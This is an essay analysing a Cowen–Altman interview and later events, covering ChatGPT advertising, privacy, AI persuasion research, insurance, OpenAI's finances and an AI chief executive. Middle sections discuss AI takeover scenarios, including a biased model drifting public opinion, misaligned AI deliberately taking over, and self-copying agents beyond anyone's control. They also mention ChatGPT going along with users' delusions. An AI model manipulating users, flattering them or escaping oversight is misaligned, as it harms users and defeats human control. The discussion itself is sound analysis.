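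Advertising grew much faster. Altman told Cowen that OpenAI would probably try ads "at some point", that they weren't its biggest revenue opportunity, and that he had no idea what they would look like on the page. Less than four months later, on 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial for American adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

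Cowen also asked whether Amazon would join Walmart in selling through ChatGPT, and Altman said that in Amazon's place he would fight back. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon signed a deal in September 2026 that opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers. Buying ads isn't the same as letting ChatGPT sell Amazon's goods, so Amazon could be cooperating on ads while still resisting sales through ChatGPT.

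The published rules are consistent with the limit Altman set. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads are labeled, normally appear below the answer, and are selected by a system separate from the chat model. Advertisers' bids help decide which ad comes first, but advertisers can't change what ChatGPT writes. Conversations about health, mental health or politics aren't eligible for ads.

OpenAI's incentives have moved closer to Google's, though. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that most ad campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or outcomes. A user who is fully satisfied with an answer has less reason to click on the ad beneath it, which is what Altman said was wrong with search. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish those measures, and people can keep trusting a product while its answers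 slowly get worse.

Outsiders can't easily check whether training has tilted ChatGPT's answers towards some products. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that labels on ads don't help users audit this. Researchers could put the same questions to free accounts and ad-free Plus accounts and compare the recommendations. That would catch a bias in the free product, but not one that OpenAI had trained into the model everybody uses.

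### Private conversations and adult users

Altman thought that a conversation with an AI doctor or lawyer should have as much legal protection as one with a human. He agreed with Cowen that courts' power to demand records would have to change. When Cowen asked whether Americans trusted AI companies the way they trust doctors and therapists, Altman said, "By revealed preference, yes," meaning that people's behaviour shows their trust. But people may confide in ChatGPT because they don't know that a court can obtain the conversation, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would accept if they knew.

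American courts haven't since given chatbot conversations the protection Altman wanted. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers that were suing it over copyright. The next month another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that a fraud defendant couldn't claim attorney–client privilege for documents he had produced with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. There is a good argument for Altman's proposal, since people in trouble need to be able to ask for advice frankly. It would also have helped OpenAI considerably in court. But doctors and lawyers get this protection along with licences, duties to the client and liability for bad advice, and Altman asked only for the protection.

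Three days before the interview, Altman had promised on X that ChatGPT would allow adults more freedom of expression, including erotica from December for those who verified their age. He said he had "kind of dashed this tweet off" and was still surprised by the controversy it caused. He concluded that people may not believe in freedom of expression as much as they say, and Cowen agreed.

Altman's principle was to "treat adult users like adults", with an exception for anyone in a psychiatric crisis. That summer OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT for everyone, mainly to protect teenagers, and he said new mental health safeguards now made it safe to relax the rules. OpenAI postponed the erotica planned for December to early 2026, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

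### Delusion, and Altman's other worry

OpenAI had introduced some of those restrictions because ChatGPT could encourage users' delusions by going along with them when asked to role-play or help write a book. Altman called this "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", and spoke of "a few basis points of people", meaning a few hundredths of one percent.

Ten days after the recording, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That is seven basis points, so Altman had the right order of magnitude. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so this was about 560,000 people. The same share of today's 1.2 billion would be 840,000. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, since many would have been ill anyway. It also doesn't count everyone affected over a year,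 because different people may show signs in different weeks.

Altman said he worried more that AI models could "accidentally take over the world", which he thought was "much scarier and more interesting" than the dangers most thinkers on AI safety focus on. He divided those thinkers into two camps. One fears that bad people will use AI to do great harm, and the other fears that a misaligned AI, one with aims its makers didn't intend, will deliberately take over the world. He thought accidental takeover got very little discussion.

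An accidental takeover would start with a large share of humanity talking to the same model. The model is trained on what people write, people pick up ideas from it, and later versions are trained on what those people write next. If the model has a slight bias, it nudges all its users the same way, and their writing then strengthens the bias, even if neither they nor the model intended it. Altman recalled someone warning him never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on him, because "they just haven't found the right thing for you yet".

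The loop works only if the chatbot pushes users in the same direction. A chatbot that flatters each user's existing opinions would drive people further apart, which is a different problem. Competition should weaken the loop too, though perhaps not by much if rival companies train their models on similar text. Altman later argued against a single superintelligence, and having several would help for the same reason. He didn't explain why he found an accidental takeover scarier than a deliberate one. A slow drift gives people years to notice and correct it, which a hostile AI might not. But people whose views have drifted don't feel that anything is wrong.

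### Are people hard to persuade?

Cowen wasn't very worried. As a professor, he had found people "pretty hard to persuade", though he allowed that he might just not be good enough at it. Altman replied, "I hope you're right."

They could both be right. Suppose a billion people use one model, and each rates some policy from 0 to 100 and votes for it if their rating is above 50. If the ratings are spread evenly, ten million people fall within each one-point band. If the model then moves everyone up by one point, a professor watching any one of them would notice nothing, but the ten million who were just below 50 have changed sides. Ordinary persuasion also moves people, but in many directions, so much of it cancels out. The model moves everyone in the same direction, so one point is enough to decide a close referendum.

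Experiments suggest that a conversation can move people by much more than one point. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular view. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). Those figures imply a total effect of about ten points per conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which would be about four points.

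*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with human advocates. In August 2025, its researchers randomly assigned online participants to one of two issues, a $15 minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. On immigration, some people talked to a chatbot, some watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing the case, and others watched something unrelated. The chatbots, from four companies, shifted opinion more than the advocates' videos did. A conversation takes longer than a one-minute video, so extra time with the argument may explain part of the gap.

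Getting someone to act is harder than changing their survey answer, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour, including responses to petitions, as well as attitudes. It found sizable effects on political behaviour.

This evidence counts against the strong version of Cowen's view. Perhaps students resist professors because professors argue less patiently than a chatbot, or have less time for each student. But the experiments don't test accidental takeover. In each of them somebody told the model which side to argue, most people had one short conversation, and no opponent answered the model. The experiments are more relevant to a product that OpenAI began testing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business.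 If conversation is 40% or 50% more persuasive than a written message for hotels as well as for politics, advertisers will want many of these agents.

### Evidence on unintended drift

A few studies come closer to Altman's worry. In one, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with models that leaned left, leaned right or were neutral. The researchers deliberately gave the models these leanings but didn't tell them to persuade anyone. People's opinions still moved towards the model's side, even when that went against their own party.

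Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested the feedback between people and machines in 2024. Their participants judged whether sets of faces were sad or happy overall, and answered "sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on those answers said "sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's judgements then became more biased. This is a small-scale version of Altman's loop, in which a slight bias grows as it passes from people to a machine and back. Political beliefs may not behave like quick judgements of faces, since people have reasons for their beliefs and friends who disagree with them.

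There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in people's speech on YouTube after its release. Nobody planned that, but picking up a word takes a speaker no effort. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed that feedback between people and models could entrench beliefs. They found sustained drops in the diversity of ideas in ChatGPT conversations after new versions came out. That fits Altman's account, but the drops may also have occurred because new versions attracted different users, or the same users with different tasks.

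OpenAI could test the idea much better than any outsider. When it releases a new version, it could assign a random half of a group of volunteers to that version, keep the rest on the old one, and survey both halves on a range of issues some months later. Opinions on a 100-point scale might have a standard deviation of about 30 points. Detecting a one-point difference with the usual 80% power would then take about 14,000 people in each half, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. This would show whether the two versions affect opinions differently, but it wouldn't detect a lean that both share. Altman told Cowen that he thinks about the problem "a lot", but he didn't mention any attempt to measure it.

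### What the interview left out

Altman was only partly right that accidental takeover gets little discussion. Misuse and deliberate takeover do get more attention, but the general idea of an accidental one had been around for years. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) argued that social media algorithms, which companies build to maximize clicks, can change users' preferences to make them more predictable. In the same year, Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* described people gradually losing control as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure at the expense of what people want. The closest match is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published nine months before the interview. It argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more of the work, without any AI planning it. Altman's emphasis on one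 model subtly persuading everyone is narrower than any of these.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, complained more broadly that the whole episode rested on an unspoken understanding that nobody would bring up existential risk (the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future) or the likelihood that AI will transform the world. He was happy to discuss hotel commissions and the other topics on those terms, but found the result absurd in places.

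The transcript mostly supports him on existential risk. Altman named deliberate takeover in half a sentence before turning to the risk he found more interesting, and Cowen didn't follow up on takeover. They came closest to discussing it when Cowen asked about AI agents that nobody owns or can trace. Altman said that an agent with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts might need "some oversight". Cowen asked what to do if it rented its computing from a semi-rogue country and nobody could switch it off. Altman didn't know, and suggested urgently solving the problem for human criminals first, since AI would be "a worse version" of it. Altman's closing question, about what to type into a finished superintelligence, assumes that the dangerous part is over, since the system has passed its safety tests and people can still supervise it.

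Mowshowitz is less persuasive on transformation, because Altman talked about vastly superhuman intelligence and a social contract that might have to change. A transcript also can't show that the two men had an informal agreement. Cowen had argued publicly since 2023 against letting fears of extinction hold AI back, so he may have preferred other questions. Altman's silence is harder to explain, because in May 2023 he had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen never asked him whether he still believed it.

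## Government insurance, companies run by AI, and prices

Cowen asked who would pay if AI did more damage than a company could cover. He said the federal government insures nuclear power plants because people are "Nervous Nellies" about them, however safe the plants are, and he worried that the government might end up insuring AI companies for the same reason.

Altman replied that once something is big enough, the government is in effect its insurer of last resort, bearing losses too large for anyone else. He expected AI to get that big, but he didn't expect officials to write the policies "in the way that maybe they do for nuclear". Cowen agreed that the government would inevitably be the insurer of last resort, but he feared it would become the insurer of first resort, which covers losses from the start. Altman said he didn't want that either and didn't think it would happen.

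### Who insures a nuclear power plant

Cowen's description of nuclear insurance was mostly wrong, and Altman went along with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 works. A plant's owner buys $500 million of liability cover for each site from a pool of private insurers. In 2025 this cost about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If an accident does more damage than that cover pays for, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A court can add 5% to those shares. Congress has to consider whether to provide more only when this money runs out, at a little over $16 billion.

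The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the second layer a "nuclear industry self-insurance system". Cowen's description better fits the contractors who do nuclear work for the Department of Energy, which indemnifies them (Department of Energy, 2023). After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the private pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of what they had available.

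But the Act also caps what the owners can owe, and a very bad accident could cost far more than the cap. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated compensation for the Fukushima disaster at about 7.9 trillion yen, then around $70 billion, excluding cleanup. In the United States, victims or taxpayers would bear most of a loss like that, and the owners pay no premium for this protection. The government is therefore the insurer of last resort for nuclear power, the same role Altman expected it to have for AI, though he thought he was contrasting the two.

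### Insurance against harm from AI

Cowen's fear is still reasonable, because governments tend to step in when private insurers leave. After the attacks of September 2001, American insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, and within 14 months Congress agreed to share the losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers are now pulling back from AI too. It argues that if they stayed, they would push companies towards safer practices by charging careful ones less.

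LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, makes a related argument using the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours, but its owner gets nothing for that, so spends too little on fire safety. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire that doesn't spread, so it has a reason to pay for precautions. An insurer covering several AI laboratories could have a similar interest in their safety. If the government covered the losses for free, that interest would mostly disappear.

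The nuclear industry's pool would be harder to copy because it spreads a loss across 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI. Five of them would each have to promise $3 billion to match the $15 billion in the second layer of nuclear coverage. Companies of their size could do that, but one accident could frighten customers and investors away from all five just when the money was due.

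The federal government doesn't seem to have an insurance scheme for AI as of December 2026, so Altman's forecast has held for a year. The forecast would fail if Congress agreed to share AI losses from the first dollar. A cap on AI companies' liability would be harder to judge, since nuclear plant owners have such a cap and still pay for the first $16 billion of losses themselves.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

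A backstop is a government promise to cover a company's debts if it can't pay, which lowers its borrowing costs. It protects lenders from a bad investment, whereas Cowen had asked about insuring against accidents. People confused the two on the day the interview came out.

On 27 October 2025, ten days after the recording, OpenAI wrote to the White House's science office, asking the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including equipment for the power grid. On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance chips for data centres. She agreed when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

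Friar soon withdrew the word. Common Dreams quotes her as writing that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". But Cowen's episode had come out the same day, and reporters covered the two remarks together. Gizmodo quoted Altman on the insurer of last resort directly after Friar, and ended the quotation just before he said he didn't expect the government to write the policies. Common Dreams misdated the episode to 6 November and presented his remark as coming despite Friar's retraction, although he had made it 19 days before she spoke. A later Gizmodo article still described Altman as "echoing" her.

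Altman replied on X on 6 November, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He added that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* reports that he instead proposed that governments build and own computing capacity and keep the profits. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he considered different from guarantees for data centres that benefit a private company.

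In the post, Altman also explained the remark he had made to Cowen, saying they had been discussing catastrophes that only a government could deal with. CIOL (2025) gives his example of an enormous cyberattack using AI. This fairly describes Cowen's question but doesn't fit all of Altman's answer. His examples in October were "various financial crises and insurance companies screwing things up", which sound more like the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG than a cyberattack. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* took him to mean that some companies are too big to fail, and he had partly invited that reading. Still, he was predicting what governments would do and wasn't asking for money.

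Altman had a harder time explaining OpenAI's letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025) reports that the AI commentator Gary Marcus and others contrasted the letter with his denial, and that Altman answered that the proposals were for the whole industry. The Decoder objected that industry-wide guarantees would still move risk to the public and help a dominant company most. That seems right. Altman's distinction has some substance, since a chip factory can sell to anyone, but OpenAI would be among its biggest customers.

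### OpenAI's spending commitments

People quickly suspected OpenAI of seeking a bailout because it had promised to spend so much. Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. The commitments included buying $300 billion of computing from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft. The chipmaker Nvidia had promised to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of it on Nvidia's chips.

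In a letter to Altman, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) estimated that OpenAI could end up $300 billion short. Her estimate is rough. She assumed revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, but left out the $90 billion that OpenAI expected for 2026 and 2027 combined, which would reduce the shortfall. She also counted all revenue as available for computing, though OpenAI has to pay its staff and other expenses, which would increase the shortfall.

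Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argued that no technology company is too big to fail in the way a bank can be, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. That is true of start-ups whose investors can afford to lose their stake. But Warren's letter cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's partners had taken on almost $100 billion of debt to build data centres for it. If OpenAI stopped paying these partners, lenders who had never invested in OpenAI would also lose money, which is closer to how a bank failure spreads.

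So far the market seems to be setting OpenAI's limits, as Altman said it should. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI backed out of an expansion of its Stargate data-centre project in Texas because of financing trouble. There is no sign of a federal guarantee for its data centres. A credit crunch would be the real test of Altman's promise, because OpenAI might then have to choose between accepting a guarantee and breaking its contracts.

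### Government shares in AI companies

Cowen had also raised the possibility that the government would become a shareholder, as it had in the chipmaker Intel and in lithium and rare earth companies. He called this a "second or third resort" and asked how OpenAI planned for it. Altman said he could imagine the government getting more involved and having strong opinions about AI companies, but added, "We just try to work with capitalism as it currently exists."

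If later reports are right, that answer left out that Altman had pitched government shareholdings to Donald Trump in early 2025, months before he spoke to Cowen (Fortune, 2026, citing the news site NOTUS). In July 2026 The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described early talks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the proposed donation at 1% to 5% of OpenAI, to go into a public wealth fund without taxpayer money. In an interview a week later, Altman said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie, 2026). No deal seems to have followed.

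At the $1.2 trillion valuation that OpenAI was discussing with investors in September, a 5% stake would be worth $60 billion, or about $175 for each American, and a 1% stake would be worth about $35 each. According to Quartz, supporters of such stakes say that taxpayers should get a return when the government subsidizes a company, while critics say that the stakes distort competition and reward political connections. Allies may also begin to distrust American AI in the way that Washington distrusts the Chinese company Huawei.

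A donated 5% stake in OpenAI would make a later government rescue more likely, because the government would lose money if OpenAI failed and would have to regulate a company whose profits it shares. This conflicts with OpenAI's position that it should be allowed to fail. The stake would not be insurance or a backstop, though, because a shareholder doesn't promise to cover anyone's losses.

### An AI chief executive

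When Cowen asked how to rebuild an organization around GPT-6 or its successors, Altman said "shame on me" if OpenAI wasn't the first big company with an AI chief executive. Cowen suggested that AI might run parts of it, such as the finance department. "No, the whole thing," Altman said. He found it useful to ask what would have to happen before an AI could do his job much better than he does, because this helped him see what to change at OpenAI now.

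Altman thought that AI might run 85% of a substantial division within "some small single-digit number of years". Neither he nor Cowen said what the 85% would measure. If it is the share of code that AI writes, an engineering division could reach 85% while people still decide everything about what to build. The forecast is much bolder if it refers to the share of decisions that AI makes without anyone checking them.

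Cowen objected that the public side of a chief executive's job is becoming more important. Altman offered to keep that part and let the AI make the decisions. Delaware, where OpenAI's business is incorporated, also requires company directors to be human, so an AI chief executive would still report to a board of people who could overrule or dismiss it.

Altman has moved a little way towards a company run by AI, though he still makes the decisions. In Rev's transcript *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he says that when he has an idea for a new product or a change of strategy, he asks OpenAI's tools about it before he asks a colleague. He expected the tools to improve as they got access to the company's documents, messages and code.

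Handing decisions over to an AI is the harder step. A chief executive spends much of the day choosing between other people's proposals, so an AI that wrote excellent plans but couldn't recognize a better one would do the job badly. Few of these choices have an answer that anyone can check quickly, so it is hard to know when an AI is ready to make them.

Poor judgement by AI would matter less for Altman's forecast about a division, because the remaining 15% could be people who catch the mistakes. If AI improves faster at routine work, such as processing invoices, than at judgement, that forecast could come true well before OpenAI has an AI chief executive. On Altman's timescale, the forecast remains open until about 2028 or later.

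OpenAI could test the larger idea without giving up control by having an AI write down what it would do at each big decision. A year later, the board could compare the AI's choices with Altman's. The board wouldn't see the results of the choices OpenAI didn't make, but it would learn where the two disagreed and which reasons had held up.

### Tiny companies and slow people

Cowen forecast that billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI would exist in about two and a half years, or roughly the spring of 2028. He had once thought it would take one year, and said he had become more pessimistic about the humans, not about the AI. Altman agreed, adding that people trust other people more than AI "even if that's irrational", and that they may want a human doctor even when an AI doctor is better.

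Very small teams could build valuable companies before chatbots existed. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012. The closest case to Cowen's forecast so far is Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs run by Matthew Gallagher and his brother. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Medvi was on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year. Gallagher used AI for much of the code, advertising and customer service. But other companies supply Medvi's doctors, pharmacies and deliveries, so most of the people who do the work aren't on its payroll. The $1.8 billion is also a measure of sales rather than the company's value, and Cowen didn't say which he meant.

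A stricter test would be a company that outside investors value at $1 billion and that has at most three full-time workers, including contractors. Even then, AI might not be the reason, since a two-person company can be worth a billion dollars because it owns a popular brand or a patent. Several such companies in ordinary lines of business would be stronger evidence.

Altman was more optimistic about how quickly people would take up ChatGPT. Cowen thought ordinary people would need to be taught how to use it, and that Altman should invest in start-ups to teach them. Altman said this wasn't a "top-of-mind problem", because ChatGPT was easy to learn and could itself teach people to use it. He suspected the share of the world's people using it weekly might rise from 10% to 30% within a year.

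That would have been about 2.5 billion people by October 2026. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly 15% of the world, so its use grew by about half, whereas Altman had thought it might triple. He had said "maybe", and the target was very high for a product that OpenAI doesn't offer in China. Some people also use rival chatbots, so the shortfall doesn't measure how many people have started using AI. But it does suggest that Cowen was right to ask about teaching, and Altman had conceded at the time that he might have "a blind spot". His admission to Senra in August 2026 that the economy was adapting slowly also suggests this.

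### Health care, food and housing

Cowen expected people to spend a lot more on health care, because AI would help invent new treatments and people would live longer to use them. Altman bet that "we spend less on healthcare". He thought AI would find cures or very cheap treatments for many diseases that doctors can now only manage, at great expense and often badly. He expected savings from drugs, devices and the delivery of care.

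Altman moved between saying that health care would get cheaper and saying that people would spend less on it, but a treatment can get cheaper while total spending on it rises. This happened with keyhole surgery for gallstones. Antonio Legorreta and colleagues studied an American health insurer's members in 1993 and found that the cost of each gallbladder removal fell by 25% after surgeons adopted the new method, but total spending on the operation rose by 11% because so many more patients had it.

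Longer lives also complicate the comparison. Suppose someone's health care costs $15,000 a year, close to the American average in 2024, and they die at 78. The lifetime total is $1.17 million. If AI cuts the yearly cost to $12,500 and the same person lives to 98, the age Cowen mentioned, the total rises to about $1.23 million. Altman would then be right about yearly spending and Cowen about lifetime spending, and most people would be very happy with the outcome.

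A year is too short to test these predictions, since new drugs take many years to develop and get approved. Researchers could settle the question by comparing the cost of treating a fixed set of diseases with total health spending per person, adjusted for inflation and age. Altman is right if both fall, and Cowen is right if total spending rises, whatever happens to the cost of treatment. Past spending supports Cowen's view, because rich countries have usually spent their savings on more health care.

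Altman said he would bet on lower food prices and would be "very disappointed" if they weren't down in a decade (by 2035). Cowen wasn't sure, and pointed out that energy might become more expensive in the short run. American farmers receive only about 16 cents of each dollar that people spend on food, and the rest goes on things like processing, transport, shops and restaurants. If AI halved farmers' costs and did nothing else, food would get only about 8% cheaper. Three or four years of ordinary inflation would offset that, so Altman's prediction probably also depends on robots in warehouses and kitchens, unless he meant prices relative to wages, and he didn't say which.

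The two men came closest to agreeing on housing. Cowen blamed the fixed supply of land and legal limits on building. Altman began to dispute the point about land, but accepted that AI couldn't overcome the other obstacles for now and said that housing "just looks super hard". He said "very strange second-order effects" might make homes much cheaper, but didn't name any. The more obvious effect would be to raise prices. If AI makes people richer and cities still restrict building, people will bid up the price of existing homes. This is likely to happen first in San Francisco, where Altman expects the AI industry to stay.
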